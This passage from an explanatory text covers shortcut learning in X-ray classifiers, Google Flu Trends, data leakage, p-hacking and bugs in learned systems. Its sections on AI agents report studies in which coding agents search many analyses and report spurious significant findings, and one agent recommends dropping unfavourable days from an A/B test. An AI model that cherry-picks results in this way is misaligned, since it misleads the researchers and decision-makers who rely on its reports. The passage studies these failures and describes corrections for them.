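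The team tested some other possible causes of the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so the size of the network did not explain it. The drop also remained when the team counted as positive only the images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. They checked this because a laboratory test had identified the Spanish positives, so some of the patients' lungs might have looked normal, making those images harder to classify.

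To find out what the networks were using, the team made saliency maps, the same kind of image that exposed the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not normally examine for COVID-19.

They also trained a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network alters images while another learns to distinguish the altered images from real ones. Once trained, it could make a negative X-ray look convincingly positive, partly by clouding the lungs, a real sign of the disease. But it often changed the markers and the borders as well. The original classifiers reliably classified the altered images as positive.

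Finally, the team edited some images directly. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The classifier's estimate of the chance that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Its estimate for the positive patient fell only slightly, to about 99 per cent. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive patient's estimate as much as the marker had, and only four raised the negative patient's estimate more.

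DeGrave and colleagues concluded that signs of disease accounted for less than half of the networks' performance. They reasoned that half of the performance had disappeared at the new hospitals and that some of the rest probably came from shortcuts present in both collections. The second point is plausible, but they did not measure how much those shortcuts contributed.

Models built by other researchers did no better. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports on three published COVID-19 detectors that had AUCs above 0.93 on test images from COVIDx, a popular public collection. Their performance dropped steeply on images from other sources. The saliency maps often highlighted bones and soft tissue, including for one image that the detector had classified correctly with 94 per cent confidence.

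In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2021), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed papers on chest X-rays and CT scans from January to early October 2020. They found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after a first screening, and had 62 left after a quality check. Even though these 62 had passed that check, the reviewers judged that none of their models was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, underlying biases or both. Shortcuts were only part of the problem.

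### Why training tends to find the shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains the general mechanism with a toy example. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features separated the two perfectly: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around.

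As with the tank photographs, the training X-rays could not show which rule people intended. When several rules give the right answers, the network tends to learn the one its training procedure reaches most easily.

The way training corrects errors helps to explain this. With the usual method, each image changes the network's weights in proportion to the gap between the right answer (1 for disease, 0 for none) and the network's estimate. At the start, the network might give a COVID-19 image a probability of 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. Once it has learned to use the marker and gives the image 0.99, the gap is 0.01 and the change is fifty times smaller. The network could still learn what infected lungs look like, but the image now changes its weights very little. Geirhos and colleagues write that this method encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

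It also suggests why Zech's network did not rely only on recognising the hospital. Two thirds of the Mount Sinai patients did not have pneumonia, so predicting from the hospital alone would have left many errors for training to correct. The network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images, about the same as the one trained only on those, so it had apparently learned something about lungs as well as the shortcut.

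Researchers call the general tendency *simplicity bias*. Geirhos and colleagues cite several experiments in which standard training biased networks towards simple functions, and others in which networks relied on a single telltale pixel and ignored the rest of the picture. Large training steps seem to favour simple patterns that many examples share, while small steps make it easier to learn complicated ones.

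What counts as simple depends on the network, though. The usual design for images applies the same small detectors across the picture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that such a network could not have taken the position shortcut with the stars and moons. They conclude that networks always learn the easiest solution. This is nearly circular unless someone can predict which solution is easiest, and they admit that this is still poorly understood.

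### Rats, students and radiologists

Animals do this as well. Geirhos and colleagues tell of rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by subtle differences in the colour of the walls. This was surprising, because rats have poor colour vision. It turned out that the rats were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for the smell, the ability disappeared. (The story comes from a colleague's recollection of the early 1990s, which he confirmed by email in 2019, so it has at least a better source than the tanks.)

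An animal that already uses a flash of light to predict food sometimes fails to learn that a second signal predicts it equally well. Psychologists call this the *blocking effect*. It looks a lot like the network that stops learning about lungs because the marker already predicts the answer, though the mechanism may be different.

The paper's human example is Bob, an imaginary student who memorises a history book the night before a multiple-choice exam and outscores Alice, who has tried to understand the subject. Unlike the classifiers, Bob presumably knows that he has only memorised the material. But his method works as long as the exam asks for facts such as how many elephants Hannibal had, and his good marks give him no reason to change it. Educational researchers call this surface learning, and one study found that it helps on multiple-choice exams and fails on essays.

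Radiologists probably use some of the same clues as the networks, which can be sensible. A radiologist who knows that an image comes from a ward full of very ill patients has good reason to expect pneumonia. Zech and colleagues point out that doctors diagnose pneumonia from the X-ray together with the patient's history and symptoms, which the networks never had.

The expectation becomes a problem if it changes what the radiologist reports seeing, because the doctor who reads the report may then count the expectation twice. The networks' training labels came from such reports. If radiologists mentioned pneumonia more readily for ward patients, the networks may have picked up part of their habit from people. Zech and colleagues did not test this, but noted that radiologists differ in how readily they mention a possible diagnosis. A radiologist who leaves Mount Sinai for a clinic in Indiana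 has a clear advantage over the networks, because she knows that she has moved and can expect less pneumonia.

### Remedies and their limits

Testing at an outside hospital can reveal shortcuts, as it did with the COVID-19 detectors, but only if the shortcuts stop working there. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by putting a tube into the chest. Many of the NIH images of this condition show the tube. A network that had learned to look for tubes might do well at hospitals everywhere but still miss the condition in emergency patients who haven't been treated yet.

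DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can also recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-ray was taken from, at hospitals that weren't in their training data. If men catch the disease more often at both the training hospitals and a new one, a network could pass a test at the new hospital partly by recognising men.

The result of a single outside test can also go out of date. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of images from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on images from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a set that extended to January 2022.

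Balanced collection deals with the problem earlier. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images, and that clinicians help design the collection. The equal-rates row in Zech's experiment shows how well this can work. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) adds support with networks, called detectives, that check a collection for particular shortcuts. The networks could identify positive images by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals.

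Balancing works only if somebody thinks of what to balance. Equal rates at Mount Sinai and NIH would not have fixed the inverted colours in Mount Sinai's emergency department. Removing a known clue has the same weakness. Geirhos and colleagues mention a hiring tool at Amazon that preferred men. Taking names off the applications would not have helped, because the tool could infer an applicant's sex from the name of a women's college. Software can help people look for such clues. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents free tools that sort through large X-ray collections and pick out images for people to check.

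Saliency maps don't require anyone to guess the shortcut in advance. DeGrave and colleagues used a method that blends the X-ray step by step with a COVID-negative one. At each step, it measures how much the classifier's output would change if one pixel changed slightly. It multiplies this by the difference between the two X-rays at that pixel, then averages over many blends and many comparison images. A pixel gets a high value if it differs from the comparison images and the classifier is sensitive to it.

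The map shows where the classifier is sensitive, but not what it has detected there. A bright patch over a left-right marker is easy to interpret, but one over the lungs could mean that the classifier has detected an infection or only that the image is sharper than the others, since sharpness affects the lungs as much as the rest of the image. The marker swap is better evidence than any map because it tests whether changing the marker changes the classifier's answer, although someone has to suspect the marker before they can run this test.

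Another remedy is to change the training. Ordinary training minimises the average error. In the example of hospitals A and B, the ten sick patients at B make up half a per cent of the images, so a network can miss all ten and barely raise the average. Engineers can instead divide the images into four groups (sick and healthy at each hospital) and train the network to reduce the error in whichever group currently has the highest. Relying on the hospital shortcut then produces a large error in training, because it misses every sick patient at B.

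This requires engineers to know the groups, so they still have to guess the shortcut. It also requires images in every group. Ten patients are very few to learn from, and some groups may have none. The COVID-19 collection that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt had no positive images from NIH and no negative ones from the online repository, so two of its four groups were empty, and no weighting of the other images could make up for that.

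### Classifiers that kept working

Some classifiers do work about as well at new hospitals. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later images from the hospital system where the model was developed, and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside collections. These appear to be the same three collections in which researchers looking for shortcuts found none based on sharpness or contrast, which makes the result more believable. The AUC was well below the 0.99 of the early COVID-19 detectors, but it barely fell on outside images. The model was still not very useful on its own, since at the chosen setting it caught only about half of the COVID-19 cases.

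Breast screening is a more encouraging case. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists then read those with the highest scores, and one read the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

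Screening with the AI system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and the radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76. Chance could explain this difference, but the trial's aim was to show that the AI group did no worse, and it succeeded.

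The trial also assigned women to the two groups at random, so both groups had a similar mix of clinics and machines. A system that had only learned to recognise the clinic could hardly have produced these results. But a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial compared radiologists using the system with radiologists working without it, so it does not show how many cancers the system would have missed on its own, or how many of its mistakes the radiologists corrected.

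## Google Flu Trends and patterns found by searching too many candidates

The X-ray classifiers found misleading clues because of how people had collected the images. Misleading clues can also turn up when someone looks through a very large number of candidates and keeps the ones that fit best. The usual example is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate flu levels in the United States from people's searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published the weekly share of doctor's visits that were for flu-like illness, but its figures came out one to two weeks late. Google could count searches within about a day.

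### How Google chose the searches

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) describe the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and calculated each one's weekly share of all searches. Then they compared each search separately with the CDC's figures in nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million small models. They did not remove irrelevant searches first, partly because irrelevant searches at the top of the results would have been a sign that the method wasn't working.

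The researchers scored the searches on 128 weeks of data, fitting each model to three quarters of the weeks and checking it on the rest. Their estimates were most accurate when they combined the top 45 searches, all of which seemed related to flu. Of the next 55, 19 seemed unrelated, including searches about high school basketball, which Americans play in winter, and "oscar nominations", which ranked 81st.

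The final formula was very simple:

logit(*P*) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(*Q*)

*P* is the share of doctor's visits that were for flu-like illness, *Q* is the share of searches that were among the 45, and logit(*P*) is the natural logarithm of *P*/(1 − *P*). The team had to fit only two numbers, β₀ and β₁, so nearly all the risk of error came from choosing the 45 searches.

They then tested the formula on the 2007–08 flu season, which they had kept out of every earlier step. The average correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.97. (A correlation of 1 means that two series rise and fall in exact step, and 0 means that they show no such relationship.)

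### The missed wave and the overestimates

In spring 2009 a new H1N1 virus, known as swine flu, reached the United States. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) found in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that Flu Trends almost completely missed this first wave. The CDC's figure peaked at 2.7 per cent of visits and Google's at 1.5 per cent. Over the whole wave, Google's estimates accounted for only about 3 per cent of the extra visits that the CDC recorded.

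Google rebuilt the model that September with about 160 searches. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, reports that the new model's estimates for the spring wave had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC's figures, compared with 0.29 for the old model's. But Google had used data from the spring wave to train the new model, so the 0.95 doesn't show that the model would have detected the wave at the time.

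Olson and colleagues measured R² separately for the period used to fit each model and the period of live use. R², the square of the correlation, is the share of the variation in the official figures that the estimates account for. Nationally, it fell from 0.91 in the fitting period to 0.64 in live use for the first model, and from 0.94 to 0.73 for the second. For New York, the first model's R² fell from 0.89 to 0.03, although the second model's was higher in live use than in the fitting period.

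In the winter of 2012–13 the error went the other way, and Google's estimate was too high. It peaked three weeks late at 10.6 per cent of visits, while the CDC's figure peaked at 6.1 per cent. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Flu Trends had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Correlation with the CDC's figures would not have revealed this, since doubling every estimate leaves the correlation unchanged. Google recalibrated the model again for 2013–14 (*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*) and stopped publishing estimates in 2015 (*Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance).

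### What chance can do with 1,000 tries

Lazer and colleagues argued that a search through 50 million terms was very likely to find some that matched the flu figures but had no real connection to flu.

Suppose a clinic has flu figures for 20 weeks, and somebody compares them with the weekly sales of 1,000 supermarket products that have nothing to do with flu. If the weeks are independent, each product has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a correlation above 0.68 or below −0.68. So about one of the products, perhaps tinned peaches, should correlate this strongly by luck, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

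Peaches look convincing on a graph because their sales rise and fall with the flu. A standard significance test gives a *p-value* of 0.001, meaning that an unrelated product would match this well only once in 1,000 tries, and researchers commonly accept anything below 0.05. The test would be right if somebody had picked peaches before looking at the figures, but peaches were the best match among 1,000 products, and the graph doesn't show the other 999. The best accidental match gets closer as the search grows. Among 50 million unrelated series, about one should have a correlation above 0.91.

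One remedy is to correct for the number of tries. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by 1,000, so each product needs a p-value below 0.00005. With 20 weeks of data, that requires a correlation of at least 0.78, and the peaches fail. But a product with a real correlation of 0.7 would fail too.

The other remedy is to compare peaches alone with the next 20 weeks of flu. If there is no real connection, the chance of another correlation that strong is again only one in 1,000. This test filters out most chance correlations but not seasonal ones. If soup sales rise every winter, they will match the flu this year and next year as well.

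### Why Flu Trends went wrong

Chance alone is a poor explanation for how well Google's 45 searches matched flu rates. With 128 independent weeks, the best of 50 million unrelated series should reach a correlation of only about 0.47 in any one region, but the fitted model averaged 0.90 across the nine regions. Chance matches would also have stopped tracking flu rates in the 2007–08 test.

But the weeks were not independent, because flu levels change gradually and the 128 weeks covered only four winters. Anything that rises in late autumn and falls in spring will fit all four, and the fifth too. Lazer and colleagues called the first model "part flu detector, part winter detector". Checking nine regions doesn't help much, because they all have winter at the same time. The 2007–08 test therefore had the same weakness as the held-out tank photographs.

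The failure in 2009 supports this. Cook and colleagues report that searches about complications of flu, such as pneumonia, made up 42 per cent of the first model's search volume, and searches about related diseases, such as strep throat, another 16 per cent. When the new virus arrived in spring, searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the official figures, but searches for symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia were too low. The season may not fully explain this, because those searches were also too low in the autumn wave.

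News coverage, a popular explanation for the later overestimates, can account for at most part of them. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned in 2009 that worried but healthy people might search for flu and inflate the estimates, and the press covered flu heavily in 2012–13. Lazer and colleagues accepted that this may have contributed, but pointed out that one winter's panic could not explain more than two years of errors.

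Lazer and colleagues suspected that changes to Google's search service contributed to Flu Trends' errors. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Someone who searched for "fever" might then click on a suggested search about flu. The timing fits, and searches for flu treatments did rise and fall with Flu Trends' errors. But Lazer and colleagues found those searches with a Google tool that looks through many searches for ones that match a given series, so this evidence has some of the same weakness they criticised in Flu Trends. Google also never published the 45 searches that Flu Trends used, so outsiders couldn't check them directly.

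The search data were still useful when combined with official data. Lazer and colleagues compared three sets of estimates on data they had not used for fitting. Flu Trends alone had an average error of 0.486, worse than the 0.311 from a model that projected forward using only the CDC's delayed figures and the time of year. Combining the two brought the error down to 0.232, about a quarter lower than that of the CDC-based model. Ginsberg and colleagues had said from the start that the system was not meant to replace traditional surveillance.

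### Leakage in scientific studies

Testing on new data protects researchers only if they choose the model without using that data. Using it to choose the model is a form of data leakage. Suppose the person at the clinic picks peaches using all 20 weeks, then sets five of those weeks aside as a test. Peaches will probably pass, because they were picked partly for matching those five weeks.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe eight types. Four come from failing to keep training and test data apart:

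- having no test set at all
- preparing both sets together, for example by filling in missing values
- choosing the model's inputs using both sets, as with the peaches
- leaving copies of the same record in both

A fifth type is an input that the model should not have, such as a patient's blood pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. In the other three, the test data do not represent the cases that the researchers make claims about. The test may include data from before the training period, the same patients may appear in training and testing, or the sample may be biased, as in an autism study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Kapoor and Narayanan also put the hospital-specific X-ray classifiers in this last group, although this is a slightly loose use of the word "leakage".

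Their 2023 article found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They keep a running list on Princeton University's web page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. The latest count, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields. The list covers only fields where somebody has looked for mistakes and reported them, so the count is not an error rate. The share of papers with problems varies widely between reviews. One review found problems in 156 of 171 papers on law, and another in 3 of 15 medical papers.

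Kapoor and Narayanan also checked one field themselves, civil war prediction. Several political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 relevant papers, 12 of which predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared all their data and code. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed a clear advantage for complex models. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. In another, some inputs were stand-ins for the outcome.

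After the leakage was corrected, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had raised the scores of both kinds of model, but complex models can exploit accidental links more easily.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 written questions about possible leakage. They report that the questions would have exposed the errors in all four papers, though they already knew the errors when they tested the questions. Narayanan says he has made such errors more than once and expects to do so again.

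### Researchers who try until something fits

People did this long before computers could. Suppose a psychologist tests an ineffective teaching method on 20 unrelated outcomes. The chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If she reports only that result, her readers are in the same position as somebody who sees only the graph of peaches. Scientists call this *p-hacking* when it is deliberate, but she could also do it unintentionally, by leaving out two pupils who were ill and then looking at the girls separately, with a sensible reason each time.

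Outsiders can rarely see what a researcher tried and dropped. Miao, Pritchard and Zou used AI to estimate what had been tried and dropped for one dataset in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026). In an earlier study, 42 research teams had analysed the same surveys to see whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Teams opposed to immigration tended to find that it does, and teams in favour tended to find the opposite.

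Miao and colleagues used *coding agents*, language models that write and run code with little step-by-step direction, to produce thousands of analyses of the same data. They kept the 4,392 that an AI reviewer judged free of major errors and compared the human teams' results with them. If the teams had reported typical analyses, about 5 per cent of their results should have fallen among the most extreme 5 per cent of the agents' results. Instead, 13.5 per cent did, as did 40 per cent of the teams' statistically significant results.

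This suggests selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used methods the agents had not tried, so some results may look extreme only because the comparison included no similar analyses.

### AI agents that search for findings

Miao and colleagues also tested whether agents would behave like the human teams. They gave some agents a short statement of belief in favour of immigration and others one against it, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses and reported one.

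The two groups of agents differed in their average estimates by 72 per cent as much as the human teams did, but their gap in statistical significance was nearly nine times the human one. A smaller gap in average estimates remained even after the researchers had shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare. A human reader would have had difficulty spotting a problem. In 31 of 40 sampled reports from this and three similar experiments, most reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics found no major error.

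Each run cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes. Someone who wanted a particular answer used to spend days on each attempt, which limited how many they made. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes the effect on A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users. People asked an AI agent whether any seven-day period had a significant result, and in some sessions the agent recommended dropping the days with unfavourable readings.

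Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often agents report significant results from data that contain no real effects. They asked four frontier agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single test of such data should give a significant result 5 per cent of the time, but the agents reported one between 54 and 98 per cent of the time. A person would reach 54 per cent by running about 15 independent tests and reporting the best, and 98 per cent by running about 76.

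The instructions probably account for part of this. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told two agents to choose, among defensible analyses, the one that best supported a given hypothesis. The estimates hardly changed. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent for one agent and from 23.4 to 24.7 per cent for the other; both increases were within the margin of error. But the first agent's overall verdict on the hypothesis flipped, so anyone who read only its conclusion would have been misled.

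### Counting the tries

Agents have one advantage over people here. Unlike a researcher, an agent that has seen the data can be reset and run again with no memory of them. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct an agent's p-value.

Their method begins by drawing many smaller samples from the data. The agent's chosen analysis is already a piece of code, so they can run it on each sample and sort the samples into those where the p-value is at least as low as the original one and those where it is higher. They then give samples from both groups to a fresh copy of the agent and count how often it chooses the same analysis again. If *p* is the original p-value, *a*₁ is how often the agent repeats its choice on the favourable samples, and *a*₀ is how often it does so on the others, then

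corrected p-value = *p* × *a*₁ / (*p* × *a*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *a*₀)

Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03, and repeats its choice on 80 per cent of the favourable samples but only 20 per cent of the others. The corrected value is 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.194), or 0.11, which is no longer significant. If the agent had repeated its choice equally often in both groups, the p-value would have stayed at 0.03.

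In simulations, this lowered the rate of false findings to nearly 5 per cent. It is also more reliable than asking the agent to restrain itself. In one example, an agent explicitly tried to limit its own search, yet it repeated its choice 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

The correction needs many runs and an agent that makes the same choice reasonably often. An instruction like "find me something interesting" might produce a different analysis every time, leaving too few repeats to count. The correction also assumes that the person wrote the instructions without looking at the data. If somebody reads the agent's first result, dislikes it and rewords the request, rerunning the agent with the new wording won't correct for the person's decision to reword it.

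Keeping records can help with that. Miao and colleagues argue that agents make selective analysis easier to carry out but also easier to audit, because software can log every model an agent tries. The company in the A/B testing study now checks completed sessions for such searches. But a log is only useful if it is complete, and a researcher can delete nine sessions and publish the result of the tenth.

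*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), a paper on experiments that use language models as subjects, similarly argues that extra runs are so cheap that this kind of search can become routine and largely invisible. It recommends that researchers publish their plan before they start, as many psychologists now do. They can still let an agent explore one part of the data freely, as long as they then test whatever it finds, once, on another part that neither they nor the agent has seen.

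## Programming bugs inside systems that learn

Google Flu Trends went wrong even though, as far as anybody outside Google knows, its code did what its engineers intended. But learned systems also depend on ordinary code, which can contain bugs. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, says that machine-learning code might make up at most 5 per cent of a mature system. Most of the rest moves data into and out of the part that learns. A bug in any of this code can make the system's answers worse for a long time before anybody notices.

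### Why these bugs are hard to notice

Anyone can check the factorial program that added instead of multiplying by working out the right answer by hand. A spam filter is much harder to check. Suppose a bug makes it sort 94 per cent of messages correctly instead of 97. Nobody knew in advance what score was possible, so 94 per cent looks like a good result. Reading the misfiled messages may not help either, because a filter with no bugs would also misfile some. As Sculley and colleagues point out, engineers need machine learning precisely when they can't write down the behaviour they want without relying on data.

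These programs also seldom crash. A neural network mostly multiplies and adds large grids of numbers, and the arithmetic still runs when the numbers are wrong. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) quotes a developer whose program loaded its data with the dimensions in the wrong order. A colour photograph, for instance, has a height, a width and three colour values at each point, and a network that expects the colours last may get them first. The developer called this a "silent bug" and added, "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did."

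Training can also compensate for a bug, which makes the bug even harder to notice. A model might estimate the price of a flat by multiplying its floor area by a weight. Flats sell for £4,000 per square metre, but because of a bug the program reads every area in square feet. Training settles on a weight of about 372 instead of 4,000, and the estimates come out right. If someone later fixes the bug without retraining the model, the weight is still 372, so a flat of 50 square metres, worth £200,000, gets an estimate of £18,600.

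Sculley and colleagues warned that when a model has been fitted to a badly calibrated input, its outputs suddenly change if somebody quietly corrects that input. Retraining the model would solve the problem, but whoever corrects the input has to know that the model uses it. In a large company, teams often feed one system's output into another without telling the first system's owners.

### Where the bugs get in

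Humbatova and colleagues tried to list all the faults that occur in systems built with neural networks. They read 1,059 bug reports, code changes and questions that programmers had posted online, and interviewed 20 researchers and developers. This gave them 375 faults of 92 types. Some are not strictly bugs, such as having too little training data. The list leaves out ordinary programming errors, which were far more common. In a random sample of 100 reports and code changes from the projects they studied, 97 had nothing specifically to do with neural networks.

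The most frequent type was a missing step in preparing the data, such as forgetting to rescale the inputs. The labels may also be wrong. A mistake in the *loss function*, the formula that measures how wrong each answer is, makes training improve the wrong quantity. A bad choice of step size in the training loop, which repeatedly adjusts the weights, can do a lot of damage. One developer changed the step size by a factor of ten or a hundred and saw accuracy change by up to 10 to 15 per cent.

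Sculley and colleagues give better examples of what happens once a system is in use. In one, a shop replaces its old product numbers with new ones but leaves both in the model as inputs. The model still relies on the old numbers for some products. A year later, the old numbers no longer seem to have any purpose, so somebody deletes the code that fills them in, and the model's predictions for those products go wrong.

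Humbatova and colleagues also asked 21 other developers which kinds of fault they had encountered and how much effort it took to find and fix them.

| Kind of fault | Had met it | Of these, said it took high effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 95% | 78% |
| Training process | 68% | 54% |
| Training settings, such as step size | 86% | 44% |
| Loss function | 65% | 31% |
| Data in the wrong shape | 67% | 0% |
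| Wrong input | 62% | 0% |

These percentages are rough because the survey covered only 21 developers. But the difference between training data and data in the wrong shape is large, and it makes sense. A program usually stops with an error message if a programmer tries to combine two grids whose sizes don't match, while bad training data produces no message. The survey probably makes bugs that produce no error message look easier than they are, because developers could only report faults that somebody had found.

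Programmers sometimes check their tests by planting bugs and seeing whether the tests catch them. Humbatova and colleagues found that the planted bugs then available for neural networks matched only 6 of the 92 types of bug on their list. Researchers still use the list to judge such work, as in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) and *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025).

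### A reversed sign at OpenAI

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training a language model to continue passages from books in a cheerful way. They describe the work in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Paid labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to give any continuation a score, *r*. Training then adjusted the language model to increase

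total = *r* − β × *d*

where *d* measures how far the model has moved from its original way of writing, and β sets how much that matters. Without this penalty, the model can drift into nonsense that the reward model happens to score highly. One model that the team trained without it wrote "easily easily easily".

Then somebody reorganised the code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, because reversing the whole total turns the penalty for strange writing into a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty and left only the score reversed. Some invented numbers show the effect:

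| Continuation | *r* | Penalty | As intended | Total reversed | Total and penalty both reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheerful | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Fluent but offensive | −3 | 0.2 | −3.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 4 | −5 | 5 | −3 |

If only the total had been reversed, gibberish would have scored highest, and the researchers would have seen at once that something was broken. Reversing both gives the highest score to fluent text that the labellers would have hated.

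The labellers were told to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, and never to choose it even if it was cheerful. The reward model therefore learned to give such text very low scores, which the bug turned into the best scores. The language model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

The program didn't crash, and the training worked very well. A graph of the reversed total would have risen steadily, as it does in a successful run, and a grammar check would have found few errors. Anyone reading a few samples would have noticed the problem, but the researchers were asleep and found out only after training finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a version of the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop the production line, so that any labeller could halt the training. A human writer who had spent weeks on cheerful stories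 and then received an order for obscene ones would probably have asked whether there had been a mistake.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

The OpenAI bug changed what the model learned, but a bug can also spoil the answers of a model that was trained correctly. In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, complained that its answers had become worse. Some suspected that the company was secretly reducing quality during high demand to save money. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) denies this and attributes the problem to three bugs in the system that delivers the answers.

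The first bug began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers for very long texts, and a routing error sent them some ordinary requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4, at first 0.8 per cent of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread work between servers unintentionally misrouted many more. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The system tended to keep sending a user's messages to the same server, so some people got a long run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

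The second bug came from a faulty setting that engineers introduced on 25 August. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and picking one at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. The faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in the context. A few people who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some of the computer code the model wrote had obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

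The third bug was the hardest to find. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates, and they added a workaround. The cause seemed to be that parts of the program calculated the probabilities with different precision and so ranked different tokens first. In late August 2025, the engineers corrected this and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. This bug made a fast method of finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results under certain conditions. As with the flat prices, a sensible correction made things worse because something else depended on the error.

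Anthropic confirmed that the third bug affected one model, Claude Haiku 3.5, and thought it might have affected two others. The company didn't publish the share of requests affected by the second or third bug, so outsiders can't tell how much damage each one did.

Anthropic tested its systems with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and tried changes on a small group of users first. One reason the benchmarks missed the bugs was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a stray word appears in the middle of a solution, the model can still reach the right answer, and a benchmark that checks only the final answer will count the solution as correct.

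The effect on test scores could also be too small to distinguish from chance. A model might normally get 80 per cent right on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. If 0.8 per cent of the questions go to the wrong server, the score can fall by at most 0.64 points, even if all of those answers are wrong. If 16 per cent go there and one in ten of the right answers among them becomes wrong, the score falls by about 1.3 points. Chance alone can move such a score by two points. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on noisy tests and promised to run them continuously on the live system, since a test that doesn't pass through the faulty routing can't detect the fault.

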